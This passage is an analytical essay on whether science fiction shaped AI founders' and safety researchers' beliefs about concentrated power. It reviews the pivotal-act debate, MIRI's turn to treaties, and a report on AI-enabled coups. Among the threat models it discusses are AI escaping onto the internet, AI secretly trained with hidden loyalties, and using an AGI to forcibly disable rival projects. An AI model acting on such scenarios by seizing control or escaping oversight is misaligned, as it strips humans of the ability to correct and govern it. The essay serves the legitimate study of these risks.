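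On the other hand, Mallaby spent more than thirty hours interviewing Hassabis and also spoke to his detractors. He had not read *Ender's Game* until Hassabis told him to. There is therefore good evidence that Hassabis identifies with Ender. But Mallaby seems to have inferred the link between Ender and the plan for a single laboratory, and the Manhattan Project explains that plan at least as well.

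### Musk and *Evil Genius*

A story can also give people a reason to distrust somebody. Musk was an early investor in DeepMind and recognised Hassabis's ability. In early 2014 he tried to buy the company, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity, but Hassabis sold it to Google. Mallaby writes that Musk went on to denounce Hassabis as an evil genius, citing as evidence a computer game called *Evil Genius* that Hassabis had once worked on. The game, which Hassabis's studio Elixir released in 2004, spoofs spy films. The player runs a villain's secret base and tries to take over the world. If Musk meant the accusation literally, it was a poor argument, since working on a game about a villain is little evidence of wanting to be one.

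Musk also made the charge more seriously. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, he emailed his co-founders Altman and Greg Brockman about hiring. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* reproduces the email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit. Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He wanted OpenAI to do whatever it took to hire the best researchers, or DeepMind would beat it.

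The phrase recalls the ring that rules all the others in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, but Musk didn't mention Tolkien. He also left it unclear whether the ruling mind would be an AI or Hassabis. Musk had reasons for concern unrelated to fiction, and could have drawn the same conclusion without having heard of *Evil Genius*. Hassabis did think that a single project would be safest, and Musk had heard DeepMind's plans at the SpaceX meeting.

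Fear of Hassabis and fear of losing to his company often appeared together. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's who also advised OpenAI, wrote to Musk that a good future was very unlikely unless someone slowed Hassabis down. Musk doubted he could do much about it. That December he told Altman and Brockman that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands, and in the same message he gave OpenAI zero chance of remaining relevant without dramatic changes. Anyone who believed both things would have had moral and commercial reasons to compete harder, and it is unclear from the emails which mattered more to Musk.

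Brockman's 2026 testimony suggests that Musk did not object to concentrated control in itself. Musk had sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of betraying the organisation's original purpose. The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk* reports that Brockman told a California jury that Musk stormed out of a meeting in 2017 after his colleagues refused to give him absolute control of OpenAI. "I actually thought he was going to hit me," Brockman said. That year, colleagues also warned Musk in writing that he might become a dictator himself.

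Brockman was defending his own company and had an interest in making Musk look bad. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it didn't necessarily accept every detail of Brockman's story. Still, his testimony fits Mallaby's judgement that Musk wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't build it himself.

Of the three points, the *Evil Genius* accusation is the most explicitly tied to fiction, because Musk named the game as his evidence. But the order of events counts against the game having shaped his view of Hassabis. It had been on sale for years when Musk invested in DeepMind, and he turned against Hassabis only after losing the company to Google. He might have learned about the game late, but the lost sale, the competition for researchers and his own wish for control would have made the two men rivals anyway. Most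 likely Musk used the game as a handy insult for someone he already distrusted, and he may have been half joking.

### Billionaires and left-wing science fiction

Other writers have made the claim about a whole generation of technology founders. The science-fiction novelist Charles Stross argued in 2023 that Silicon Valley's billionaires "grew up reading classic American science fiction" and are now trying to make both the stories and their dangerous politics real. He repeated a well-known joke in which a company proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus, from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. Stross thinks the billionaires have mistaken fictional warnings for plans to follow.

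Boucher and McAvan, literary scholars at Deakin University in Australia, quote Stross in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (2026). They then ask why libertarian billionaires who oppose unions and want minimal government so admire Iain M. Banks, a socialist who detested the super-rich and imagined a society without money.

The founders' admiration for Banks's Culture novels is well documented. Musk has called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described, and he named his family office Excession, after a Culture novel. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called Banks "a huge personal favourite" when the company was trying to make a Culture television series. Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his public reading list in 2015. Hassabis has called the novels "formative" and "the best picture of a post-AGI future". Amodei wrote in *Machines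 of Loving Grace* that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy". The evidence for Altman is weaker and comes from commentators, cited by Boucher and McAvan, who associate OpenAI's vision with the Culture.

Stross's joke depends on readers taking from a book the opposite of what its author intended. Readers certainly do this, but it makes influence hard to trace, because a novel's plot is then a poor guide to what any particular person learned from it. In both interviews, for example, Mallaby describes *Ender's Game* as the story of a boy who saves humanity, and he leaves out the officers' deception and Ender's remorse. The LessWrong reviewer takes being like Ender to mean playing a pivotal role between two groups of intelligences.

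The Millicosm reviewer found a lesson about management in the same novel. Ender has to keep a tired team committed through repeated ordeals, which the reviewer thought Hassabis had failed to do at Google DeepMind. The review came out soon after Hassabis stopped running the laboratory and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* announced. Neither reviewer mentions that Ender destroys a species that no longer meant any harm, though the novel's ending is mostly about this.

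The template view is almost impossible to refute if any lesson can follow from any book. Critics can count a founder who agrees with Banks as a follower, and one who disagrees as a follower who misread him. Boucher and McAvan also quote the writer Sam Freedman, who points out that cyberpunk, a genre set in bleak high-tech futures, was dominant when the founders were growing up. Freedman thinks the founders see those futures as prophecies of a world they must escape, whereas Stross thinks they build what novelists warned against. Either could be right about particular people, but a critic who can switch between the two explanations can't be proved wrong. To make the claim testable, a critic has to say which part of a book supports the supposed lesson and what a reader who learned it would do.

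Boucher and McAvan argue that the Culture novels are ambivalent, so a reader can find support for elite rule in them without completely misreading them. Rule by the Minds leaves the Culture's free and equal citizens with little politics to do, and the novels follow the agents of Special Circumstances on thrilling missions in which they do evil to bring about good. Boucher and McAvan compare this to the ideas of the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign as whoever decides when an emergency justifies suspending the normal rules. A founder who expects AGI within a few years and is sure of their own good intentions might easily think that such an emergency has arrived.

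They argue that science fiction supplies "ideological readymades", prestigious pictures of the future that founders can use to explain or justify what they are doing. They do not say that the novels caused anyone's decisions, and they write that science fiction is not "strictly determinative". They trace the founders' outlook to what Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron called the "Californian Ideology" in the 1990s, a mixture of bohemian culture, faith in technology and free-market politics. In their view, the billionaires express their industry's ideology but did not create it. If this is right, most founders would want much the same things without Banks, but would find it harder to make them sound attractive. That could still matter, because a company that can describe a wonderful future will find it easier to recruit staff and reassure the public, and its founder may have fewer doubts.

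Banks's Culture novels are more likely than *Ender's Game* to have influenced Hassabis. Mallaby told The Progress Network that Hassabis read a lot of science fiction in his formative years and liked Banks. He said the Culture was Hassabis's vision of how people could flourish alongside superintelligent machines, which would be too busy with their own games and intrigues to bother humans. Hassabis himself calls the books formative, which is some evidence that he read them before forming his views and credits them with shaping those views. But people can believe they would live well alongside such machines whether they want one laboratory or many to build them. It is also impossible to know how hopeful Hassabis would have been without reading Banks.

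The evidence about the other founders is weaker. Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* eleven years after starting Facebook. Ferriss said from memory that *Ender's Game* was once the only book on Zuckerberg's Facebook profile, which would have been early enough to influence him, but Ferriss didn't know what Zuckerberg had taken from it. Bezos had a television series to promote. Amodei used the Culture to illustrate principles he had already set out in his essay. Peter Thiel, who invested in DeepMind, and people around him have named companies after things in Tolkien, but founders can choose such names whatever they believe about power.

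Stross's claim is the hardest to test because it covers so much. Besides Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein, he mentions Tolkien, the novelist Ayn Rand and the magazine editor John W. Campbell, and Boucher and McAvan conclude that he must be describing an intellectual atmosphere rather than particular books. That atmosphere may well have affected people who grew up in it, but the writers who created it disagreed about power. In *The Lord of the Rings* the heroes must destroy the ring because nobody can be trusted to use it, while in Asimov's *Foundation* novels a small group of experts secretly guides the course of history, mostly for the better. Many founders read both, so Stross would have to explain why they learned about power from Asimov and not from Tolkien.

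## The view that arguments came first and stories only illustrate them

In a forcible pivotal act, the first team with a powerful AI uses it to stop everyone else's projects. Supporters of this idea have written down their reasons at length, and those reasons do not include novels. The idea sounds more like the plot of a thriller than anything else people in AI safety have proposed, so it would be a likely example if the community had taken any of its beliefs about power from novels.

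### The argument for a pivotal act

The best-known statement is *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky expects an AI far more capable than people to wipe them out if it has the wrong goals. Its makers must therefore get those goals right on the first attempt that matters, because they would not survive to learn from a failure as engineers usually do.

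He then argues that several groups will reach this point within a short time, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He estimates that two years after the leading group becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be too. He expects the computing power required to keep falling, so that weaker and weaker groups follow. An agreement among the largest companies to hold back would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

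He thinks at least one of these groups will be careless. His example was Facebook's AI laboratory, whose leaders he accused of openly scorning talk of AGI safety. He therefore argued that a careful team can't make the world safe by building something weak and harmless. A sponge is perfectly safe, but building one wouldn't stop Facebook from building a dangerous system six months later.

The last premise is that persuasion won't stop every AI developer. Yudkowsky thought that having an AI improve public debate by posting well-argued scientific explanations on Twitter would be "cool" but wouldn't stop Facebook. He thought that even if somebody did stop Facebook, an open-source project might destroy the world a year later.

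He concluded that while only one or a few groups have AGI, they must use it for a pivotal act. He argued that the act has to be drastic, because if a mild measure were enough, people could take it today without AI. He said he didn't advocate his usual example, burning all GPUs, and had chosen it to show roughly how powerful the AI would need to be. He also wrote that every known pivotal act was outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.

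*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (Bensinger, 2023) divides a similar case into numbered premises. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, wrote it after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a clear statement of the case. He defended the claim that AGI would spread quickly by pointing out that other groups had taken less than ten years to match GPT-3 or ChatGPT, but he allowed that a strict enough global ban could stop the spread.

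The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the premise about persuasion. Someone who accepts the premises about the danger, the number of groups and the carelessness of at least one could just as well campaign for a treaty. They need a pivotal act only if they think governments won't agree in time. Bensinger wrote that MIRI was more pessimistic about governments than other people were, perhaps mainly because it expected AI to improve very suddenly. He thought MIRI's low opinion of governments in general mattered less.

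None of these premises rests on a story. Yudkowsky cites the spread of chips, the speed at which companies copy one another, and AlphaZero, a program that overtook all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. This evidence may be weak, but a critic can examine it without having read *Ender's Game*. The mathematician John von Neumann reasoned similarly about nuclear weapons when he argued that the United States should attack the Soviet Union before it could catch up.

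### How the number of projects changes the risk

A simple calculation explains why the number of projects matters so much. Suppose each project has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, whatever happens to the others. The chance that one project gets through safely is 0.95, and the chance that ten all do is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 40 per cent. With twenty projects it is about 64 per cent. In general, *n* projects that each carry a risk *p* give a total risk of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The figures here are invented, and other choices give very different totals:

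| Risk per project | 1 project | 10 projects | 20 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | 99% |

Someone running the first project might accept a 5 per cent risk and still be alarmed by the nineteen projects behind it. Stopping those nineteen would cut the total risk from 64 to 5 per cent, provided stopping them did no harm.

The *Pivotal act* entry makes a similar point with a deck of cards. Most cards are harmless, but a few are aces, which represent superintelligences. Red aces are good, black aces are fatal, and the dealing continues until an ace turns up. Removing one harmless card or dealing 1 per cent more slowly changes very little. A card that permanently stopped the dealing, or turned most of the remaining aces red, would make a large difference.

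The calculation assumes that the projects' risks are independent. If all the teams use the same methods and overlook the same flaw, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and ten projects may be only slightly more dangerous than one. Later teams might also learn from an earlier team's near miss.

Yudkowsky puts the risk so far above 5 per cent that the number of projects hardly matters. He wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people, and that nobody was on course to build even that. At those odds, the first project would probably cause a catastrophe that prevented any later ones. The arithmetic is therefore a stronger reason for a pivotal act for people who trust the first team than for those who, like Yudkowsky, doubt that any team could carry one out safely.

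### Critch's objection

Critch published *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* shortly before *AGI Ruin* to answer an argument he had often heard in conversation. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world let every project continue, one of them probably would. But he didn't think the first team to build AGI should stop the others by force. Much of his case was that merely intending to do so would cause harm in the years before anyone had AGI.

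A laboratory with this plan would have to hire people who were willing to act against the rest of the world, or at least didn't mind. Other institutions would become reluctant to work with it. As it grew, its staff would start to distrust colleagues who had doubts. Some people would leave and tell rival companies about the plan. Staff at those companies would fear for their property and even for their own safety, since an attack on their hardware might go wrong and hurt them. The companies would then try harder to reach AGI first and take more risks. If the laboratory reached AGI first, its people would feel pressure to act at once, before anyone could shut them down.

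Such a team would also have a strong reason for secrecy. One commenter pointed out that the nearest government might seize an AGI as soon as it learned that one existed.

The earlier arithmetic can include the effect on rivals. Suppose fear of the plan doubles every project's risk, from 5 to 10 per cent. If the plan works, only the first project runs and the total risk is 10 per cent. If it fails, all ten run and the total is about 65 per cent, compared with 40 per cent without the plan. The plan would need more than a 45 per cent chance of working to break even, not counting any harm from the attack itself. If fear raised each project's risk only to 6 per cent, a 15 per cent chance would be enough. Critch gave no figures, and nobody knows how much a laboratory's intentions would frighten its competitors. One commenter thought the effect would be small because companies already had many other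 reasons to race.

Critch accepted that force might sometimes be necessary. He wanted humanity to develop ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escaped onto the internet, but he didn't want AGI companies to control them. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he imagined a far more secure internet with a network of devices that could send out electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment running a rogue AI. He would call this a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built or installed part of it.

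He thought a process would be safer because it could happen piece by piece, and easier because no single group would alarm everyone by trying to change the whole world. He also warned chief executives that an employee who will break into other companies for the greater good might one day walk out with their own company's AGI on a thumb drive.

### The replies

Yudkowsky answered that Critch's proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. In a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He called the body in charge a "world global dictatorship" and asked whether it would stay friendly to its citizens. He said he talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how scary such measures are. His questions were fair, but they apply at least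 as much to a laboratory acting alone.

Other replies questioned whether governments could be persuaded to act. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, compared AI to gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous. People know what a plague is, and no huge industry depends on the experiments, yet governments had not banned them. He asked why demonstrations of alarming AI would have more effect. He thought one group acting alone was many times more likely to succeed than an attempt to get the world's governments to act together, even after allowing for the reactions that worried Critch. Yudkowsky likewise told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, as an easier test.

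Bensinger complained that Critch used "safer" both for projects that are unlikely to cause a disaster themselves and for projects that make a disaster less likely overall. A project can be safer in the first sense but not the second. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented some harm from bad tests, but the shortage of tests did much more harm. Similarly, a laboratory that refuses to carry out a pivotal act may do nothing wrong itself but fail to stop another laboratory from destroying the world. Bensinger was happy to discuss pivotal processes as well, but he objected to making pivotal acts shameful to talk about. If one turned out to be necessary, he wanted people to have spent years planning it carefully.

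One of Critch's supporters asked what the team would do after melting the GPUs. The commenter argued that every government would treat the team as an enemy and that countries would rebuild their chip factories. The team would need to defeat every army in the world, and would then have to govern or control those who governed. Wentworth suggested that AI-written propaganda might win governments over instead, but the commenter considered this just another way of taking power. If the commenter is right, a pivotal act would last only as long as somebody enforced it, so a lasting one would require something close to a singleton.

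Stories did come up in these discussions, but mostly to make a point more vivid. The arguments in the following examples would be the same without the references. One of Critch's supporters borrowed a line from *Star Wars* to complain that people were joining the dark side when they were supposed to destroy it. Another imagined drones killing everyone who worked on AGI except those with Voldemort's Dark Mark. In *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, a commenter considering a ban on chip factories called it going "full Butlerian Jihad", after the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels.

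Wentworth blamed fiction for the opposition to pivotal acts. He thought people learn from stories what good people do, and that no fictional hero ever sacrifices one bystander to save ten. He suspected many critics disliked pivotal acts because they sounded like something a villain would do. He sometimes advised people to think of themselves as villains. If he is right, stories discourage people from seizing power, the opposite of what Stross believes. But Wentworth was guessing at his opponents' motives, much as Stross was at the billionaires'.

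### Different assumptions about speed

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, thought the two sides were partly talking past each other. She agreed that a forcible pivotal act would look hostile and might provoke others to strike first. But she pointed out that Critch and other critics tend to assume AI will improve gradually, with several groups at a similar level, whereas the plan they criticise is meant for a world where AI improves very suddenly and one group pulls far ahead.

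Critch's advice makes sense if AI improves gradually. Laboratories would have years to show governments what their systems could do, and no team would be strong enough to shut down the rest. Planning to do so would only make everyone more afraid. If progress is sudden, an AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks. There would be little to show governments beforehand and no time to negotiate afterwards, so whatever the first team did would matter enormously.

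Kosoy therefore asked how a team in the sudden world could still act relatively cooperatively if it could not set up a multinational project. She mainly suggested that the team promise never to make anyone regret supporting it or failing to oppose it. She said it should also obey the law, except where breaking it was absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war, or to let certain mistreated prisoners leave for new colonies in space. She thought MIRI had made a big mistake by discussing pivotal acts without saying that the team should at least try to follow the law.

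A commenter asked how anyone could tell in advance which world they were in. He worried most about plans that would slightly improve humanity's chances in the sudden world but do enormous damage in the gradual one. Kosoy admitted that the evidence was far from conclusive either way but thought the sudden world was likely enough to deserve some planning.

Their exchange shows how a factual disagreement can look like a disagreement about power. Two people might both hate the idea of one company controlling the world, but one might still support a pivotal act because they expect AI to improve within weeks. Knowing their favourite novels would not help much in predicting which of them supported it, unless the novels also affected how fast they expected AI to improve.

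### What people said about power from 2006 to 2026

If these beliefs came from stories, one might expect them to be about as stable as people's attachment to those stories. Hassabis still admires the Culture novels, and people on LessWrong still quote HPMOR, but they and their colleagues have considerably changed what they say about who should control AI.

In 2006 Bostrom published his singleton paper in a philosophy journal, writing up remarks he had first published in 2002. He based his forecast partly on the historical move from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. He thought a singleton might come from a sudden lead in AI or nanotechnology, or more slowly, with support growing as global problems became more obvious. A catastrophe might speed this up, as the two world wars had led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. He warned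 that trying to create a singleton by force could be damaging and dangerous if opponents were strong. The works he cites are non-fiction on nanotechnology, space colonisation and the history of cooperation.

MIRI was more ambitious for itself. Yudkowsky and two donors founded it in 2000, under another name, to create a "friendly" AI that could improve itself. In a video posted in 2011, he said that somebody had to build such an AI and that "'someone' is us". By 2013 MIRI had softened this goal in new bylaws, which put research, raising awareness and giving advice first and committed it to building a superhuman AI only "as necessary".

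MIRI (2017) then described how things might go well if some project, not necessarily its own, built a "minimal aligned AGI". This would be just capable enough to end the "acute risk period", when AGI could cause extinction. Some readers thought MIRI was announcing a plan to build it. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explained that MIRI was not trying to develop AGI and had only described what it would be least surprised to see if the future turned out well.

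In 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the research it had started in 2017 had "largely failed". *Pivotal acts means something specific* says that its author first heard people discussing the phrase "pivotal act" in 2020, and that more people took it up after MIRI released a series of conversations in late 2021. The argument about force was therefore most public in 2022, after MIRI had lost confidence in its best idea for making a powerful AI safe.

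In late 2022 Katja Grace asked why people who feared AI had thought so little about slowing it down. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises the blogger Scott Alexander's reasons for doubt. He had suggested that activists would mainly slow down the United States and the more careful companies, so somebody more reckless would develop advanced AI first. This is close to the fourth premise of the pivotal-act argument, and people who never supported a pivotal act also believed it.

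Opinions changed quickly after the release of ChatGPT. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. He wanted governments to enforce it through an international agreement, if necessary by bombing data centres that broke the agreement. Critch had argued that humanity as a whole should prepare to destroy dangerous hardware, and a year before the *Time* article Yudkowsky had dismissed that idea as a fairy tale. He was still willing to use force, but now he wanted states to use it. Wentworth later wrote that he should lose some credit for his comment about gain-of-function research, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development, though he still didn't expect a ban.

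MIRI (2024) confirmed that it had changed its strategy the year before. Its main aim was now to get major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It expected to prioritise policy and public communication over research, because it doubted that researchers would solve the technical problem without a halt. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for a wide audience.

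Other people were becoming more worried about what humans would do with AI that worked perfectly. In 2023, in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander had found it hard to care much who won a race to superintelligence as long as the AI stayed under control. He reasoned that China's leader, Xi Jinping, put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that a ruler with a superintelligence would not need camps because nobody could revolt.

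In April 2025 Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, published a report on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The report treats a small team with a well-behaved AI as one of the main threats, whereas the pivotal-act argument treats such a team as humanity's best hope. It argues that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI could replace them. A president might deploy an army of AI systems that obeyed nobody else. The head of a company might secretly train its AI to be loyal to them, even after the government had bought it. A few insiders might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover. The report recommends auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties and giving more than one group access to the strongest AI.

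By 2026 Hassabis too was looking to governments rather than a single laboratory, and *Demonstrating Restraint* had warned that even approaching a decisive strategic advantage was dangerous. This does not mean everyone had abandoned the older view, since LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* page lists posts on the subject from as late as June 2025.

### What the dates can and cannot show

The order of events counts most clearly against the idea that HPMOR gave Yudkowsky his ambitions, because he helped found an institute to build a world-changing AI ten years before he published the first chapter. If the two are linked, he probably put his existing ideas into the novel. *AI 2027*, which came out in the same month as the coups report, also looks more like a belief turned into a story than the reverse, since Kokotajlo had already worked on forecasting at OpenAI.

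A book that stays the same can't explain by itself why its readers changed their minds. People at MIRI gave other reasons for changing theirs. Their research had failed, which made it harder to believe that a careful team could use a powerful AI safely, and governments had begun to pay attention, so persuasion seemed more likely to work. The argument for a pivotal act depends on both questions, and as MIRI's answers shifted, it moved from favoring the use of AI for a rescue to favoring treaties. It still believed in the danger, and it still expected several groups to build AGI and at least one to be careless. People who hold a conclusion because of an argument would be expected to change it in this way.

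People can still be selective about which arguments they find convincing. Two of the premises closely resemble features of popular plots: one group suddenly gains an overwhelming lead, and the authorities can't help. Someone who has read many such stories may find both premises natural and demand less evidence for them. Yudkowsky had warned readers against treating invented events as evidence, but knowing about a bias doesn't reliably protect people from it.

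The evidence for a sudden lead leaves much to intuition. In a comment on *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger quoted a 2017 MIRI estimate that fifty copies of John von Neumann, with a large support staff, would have an even chance of developing advanced nanotechnology within 25 years. MIRI assumed that a group with such technology early enough could gain a decisive advantage. Bensinger described the figures as rough and intuitive. A commenter on Critch's first post, who had worked on hardware, thought that people who talked about GPU-melting nanomachines were ignoring how long it takes to build anything. The commenter wrote that people who assumed a superintelligence could skip the delays were "living in a world just as fictional as HPMOR". According to the commenter, components take 12 to 15 weeks to arrive, the first design never works, and somebody has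 to build the factory.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, made a more general version of this criticism in a discussion with Bensinger. He suspected that people start with a feeling about whether big changes tend to be smooth or sudden, then search for arguments in a way that mostly turns up support for it. Bensinger disagreed. He said he expected a sudden jump because of specific facts about intelligence. He gave the example that human brains never evolved special machinery for physics or chemistry, yet once people could do one science, they could do them all.

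Kulveit did not say where the feeling came from. It might equally have come from novels, the history of the atomic bomb, or mathematics, where a single insight can solve a problem overnight. To attribute it to novels, researchers would have to show that reading them made people expect a lead to come more suddenly.

A further difficulty is that some beliefs stayed the same. Bostrom in 2006, Yudkowsky in 2022 and Forethought in 2025 disagreed about who should hold power, but all took seriously the possibility that a small group could use advanced technology to dominate everyone else. A constant influence, such as a shared love of science fiction, could help explain why this belief persisted. It may also have persisted because it is correct, or because these writers had read one another.

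The stories also changed somewhat. Yudkowsky started *Project Lawful* in 2021, two years before MIRI turned to treaties, and much of its appeal lies in dath ilan, a world that has agreed to hold back its computers. He had invented dath ilan in 2014. Thinking about such a world may have made a global halt easier for him to imagine, or he may have written about it because he already wished real governments would behave that way. Either way, dath ilan could have influenced readers who encountered it before any argument for a treaty.

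The dates also reflect what people published, which may differ from what they believed. Bensinger guessed in 2022 that most people who thought a pivotal act was necessary were unwilling to say so because they feared the reaction. Tact may therefore explain some of the later silence about force, especially once MIRI was trying to win over governments. And different people wrote the coups report and *AGI Ruin*, so the report is evidence that the debate had broadened, but not that anyone in particular had changed their mind.

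The dates are least informative about people who joined the field after 2010. Yudkowsky developed his arguments before he wrote his novel, but a student who read HPMOR at sixteen and *AGI Ruin* at twenty-five encountered the novel first.

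## The view that fiction helps people see the dangers of power

The third view is that stories such as HPMOR are useful to people who work on AI mainly as warnings about power. HPMOR has a hero, but Professor Quirrell also serves as a warning to its readers. No government or company has ever had machines that could replace all its soldiers and officials, so there are no past cases to study. A novelist can still work through how a takeover might go, and readers who have followed one in a story may recognise the early signs of a real one.

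Anyone who defends this view has to answer Yudkowsky, who argued years before he wrote his novel that people should keep fiction out of serious discussions of AI. According to LessWrong's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, he coined the title phrase in a 2003 talk.

### Why invented events are not evidence

Yudkowsky set out the argument in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. When he tried to bring up advanced AI, more than half the time people first mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They didn't believe the films, but they reasoned as if the events had happened on another planet. He thought asking "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" was like asking whether it had led to nuclear war on Alpha Centauri.

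Even a thousand novels in which a lone genius conquers the world show only what novelists chose to write, and novelists have to entertain their readers. Similarly, *Star Trek*'s Borg, who are part human and part machine, teach viewers nothing about what brain implants do to people, however many Borg they watch, because the Borg are cold and ruthless only because scriptwriters made them so. Seeing three real zebras run fast does teach someone about zebras, because nobody picked those three to make a point. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's observation that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out, though this may be much more likely than a victory over robot warriors.

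Storytellers also can't write "I don't know". Yudkowsky parodies a story that tries to, in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent. A real storyteller has to choose one weapon, and every such choice makes the story less likely to match the future. A plot with ten independent details, each 80 per cent likely, has only an 11 per cent chance of being right about all ten. But readers remember the plot as one thing with a short name, and the details make it feel more probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found this effect among professional forecasters in 1982. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations, and another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations.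 The second group gave the higher probability, which can't be right, because relations could also break off without an invasion.

The essay's most important point for beliefs about power is that a story sets where a discussion starts, even for people who reject the story. Yudkowsky calls the claim that AIs will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, a 100-bit proposition, meaning one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰. Singling it out as worth considering takes about 98 bits of evidence, and making it nearly certain takes only a few more. People who begin by asking "*The Matrix*: yes or no?" have skipped gathering most of the evidence needed to single it out. They may well answer no, but they will have spent the conversation on who would win a war between humans and machines. In the same way, people who begin by asking which laboratory should control AGI may never ask whether any single laboratory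 should control it.

Yudkowsky offered an argument and some anecdotes, but didn't measure how much harm stories do. In one anecdote, somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a person who didn't exist.

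### Insight, and stories as models

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on LessWrong, replied in 2010 with *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight*. Dai agreed that fiction provides little evidence but argued that it can provide insight, and he credited one work from 1992 with several insights that had greatly influenced his life. For Dai, a main form of insight is a hypothesis that someone had never considered but that deserves a probability well above zero. A perfect reasoner would not need insight because it would already have thought of every hypothesis. People have limited time and imagination, so they can be badly wrong about the future without misjudging any evidence, because they never thought of the right possibility.

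Before reading HPMOR, a person may never have considered that a politician might secretly create the emergency he then offers to solve. After reading about Quirrell, they can look for this when somebody demands emergency powers. They still need history books to judge how often it happens.

In practice, a story's insights are harder to separate from its distractions. Dai asked whether people could learn to do this, and did not claim to know how. One commenter recalled that *Nineteen Eighty-Four* had seemed to give them "an amazingly useful new perspective", but said it had made them too paranoid and they later had to review what they had taken from it. Another thought that in a sane world people would get such ideas from serious analysis of what could happen, because storytellers choose settings to entertain.

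Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar at Cambridge, and Claire Craig, a former director of the British Government Office for Science, go further than Dai. In *Storylistening* (2022), they argue that governments should collect evidence from stories and use it alongside scientific evidence. They focus on what groups can learn from stories, and note that there is surprisingly little evidence for the popular belief that reading stories makes individuals kinder. The uses they describe include modelling and anticipation. A model represents some parts of a system and leaves out the rest. Jane Austen's novels model the social rules of middle-class England but leave out war and colonialism. Kim Stanley Robinson's *Aurora* (2015), set on a starship that has to recycle everything, partly models the government and habits that a society without waste would need.

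Their examples suggest that the idea is both promising and dangerous. Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), about the last survivors of a nuclear war, and Herman Kahn's calculations of death rates both informed American policy in the 1960s. Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, said that the film *Contagion* had helped him see the importance of planning early for vaccines. But they also report that young employees in Westminster are given copies of *The Godfather* as a guide to politics. Mario Puzo's novel is about a man whom power ruins, so people are using a warning as a guide, much as Stross would expect.

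Dillon and Craig suggest some safeguards against this. Readers should ask whether a story's particular events stand for anything general, and should compare what they learn with other kinds of evidence. They should also look for the stories that nobody is telling, because the most "charismatic" ones draw attention away from everything around them. In an article on their book's launch, Dillon and Craig added that some stories contain wrong models of cause and effect, and that studying a single story doesn't count as storylistening. By that standard, Hancock was not storylistening, because he drew his lesson from one film, even though the lesson happened to be a good one.

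### *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and how long dictatorships last

George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is probably the best-known warning about concentrated power in English. In *Orwell and fictional evidence for dictatorship stability* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who then worked with Bostrom at Oxford, complained that people were treating the novel as evidence that dictatorships are stable. He had heard others argue, and had argued himself, that dictatorship is an "absorbing state", one that societies can enter but not leave. If revolutions did become impossible, every democracy would eventually become a dictatorship and remain one.

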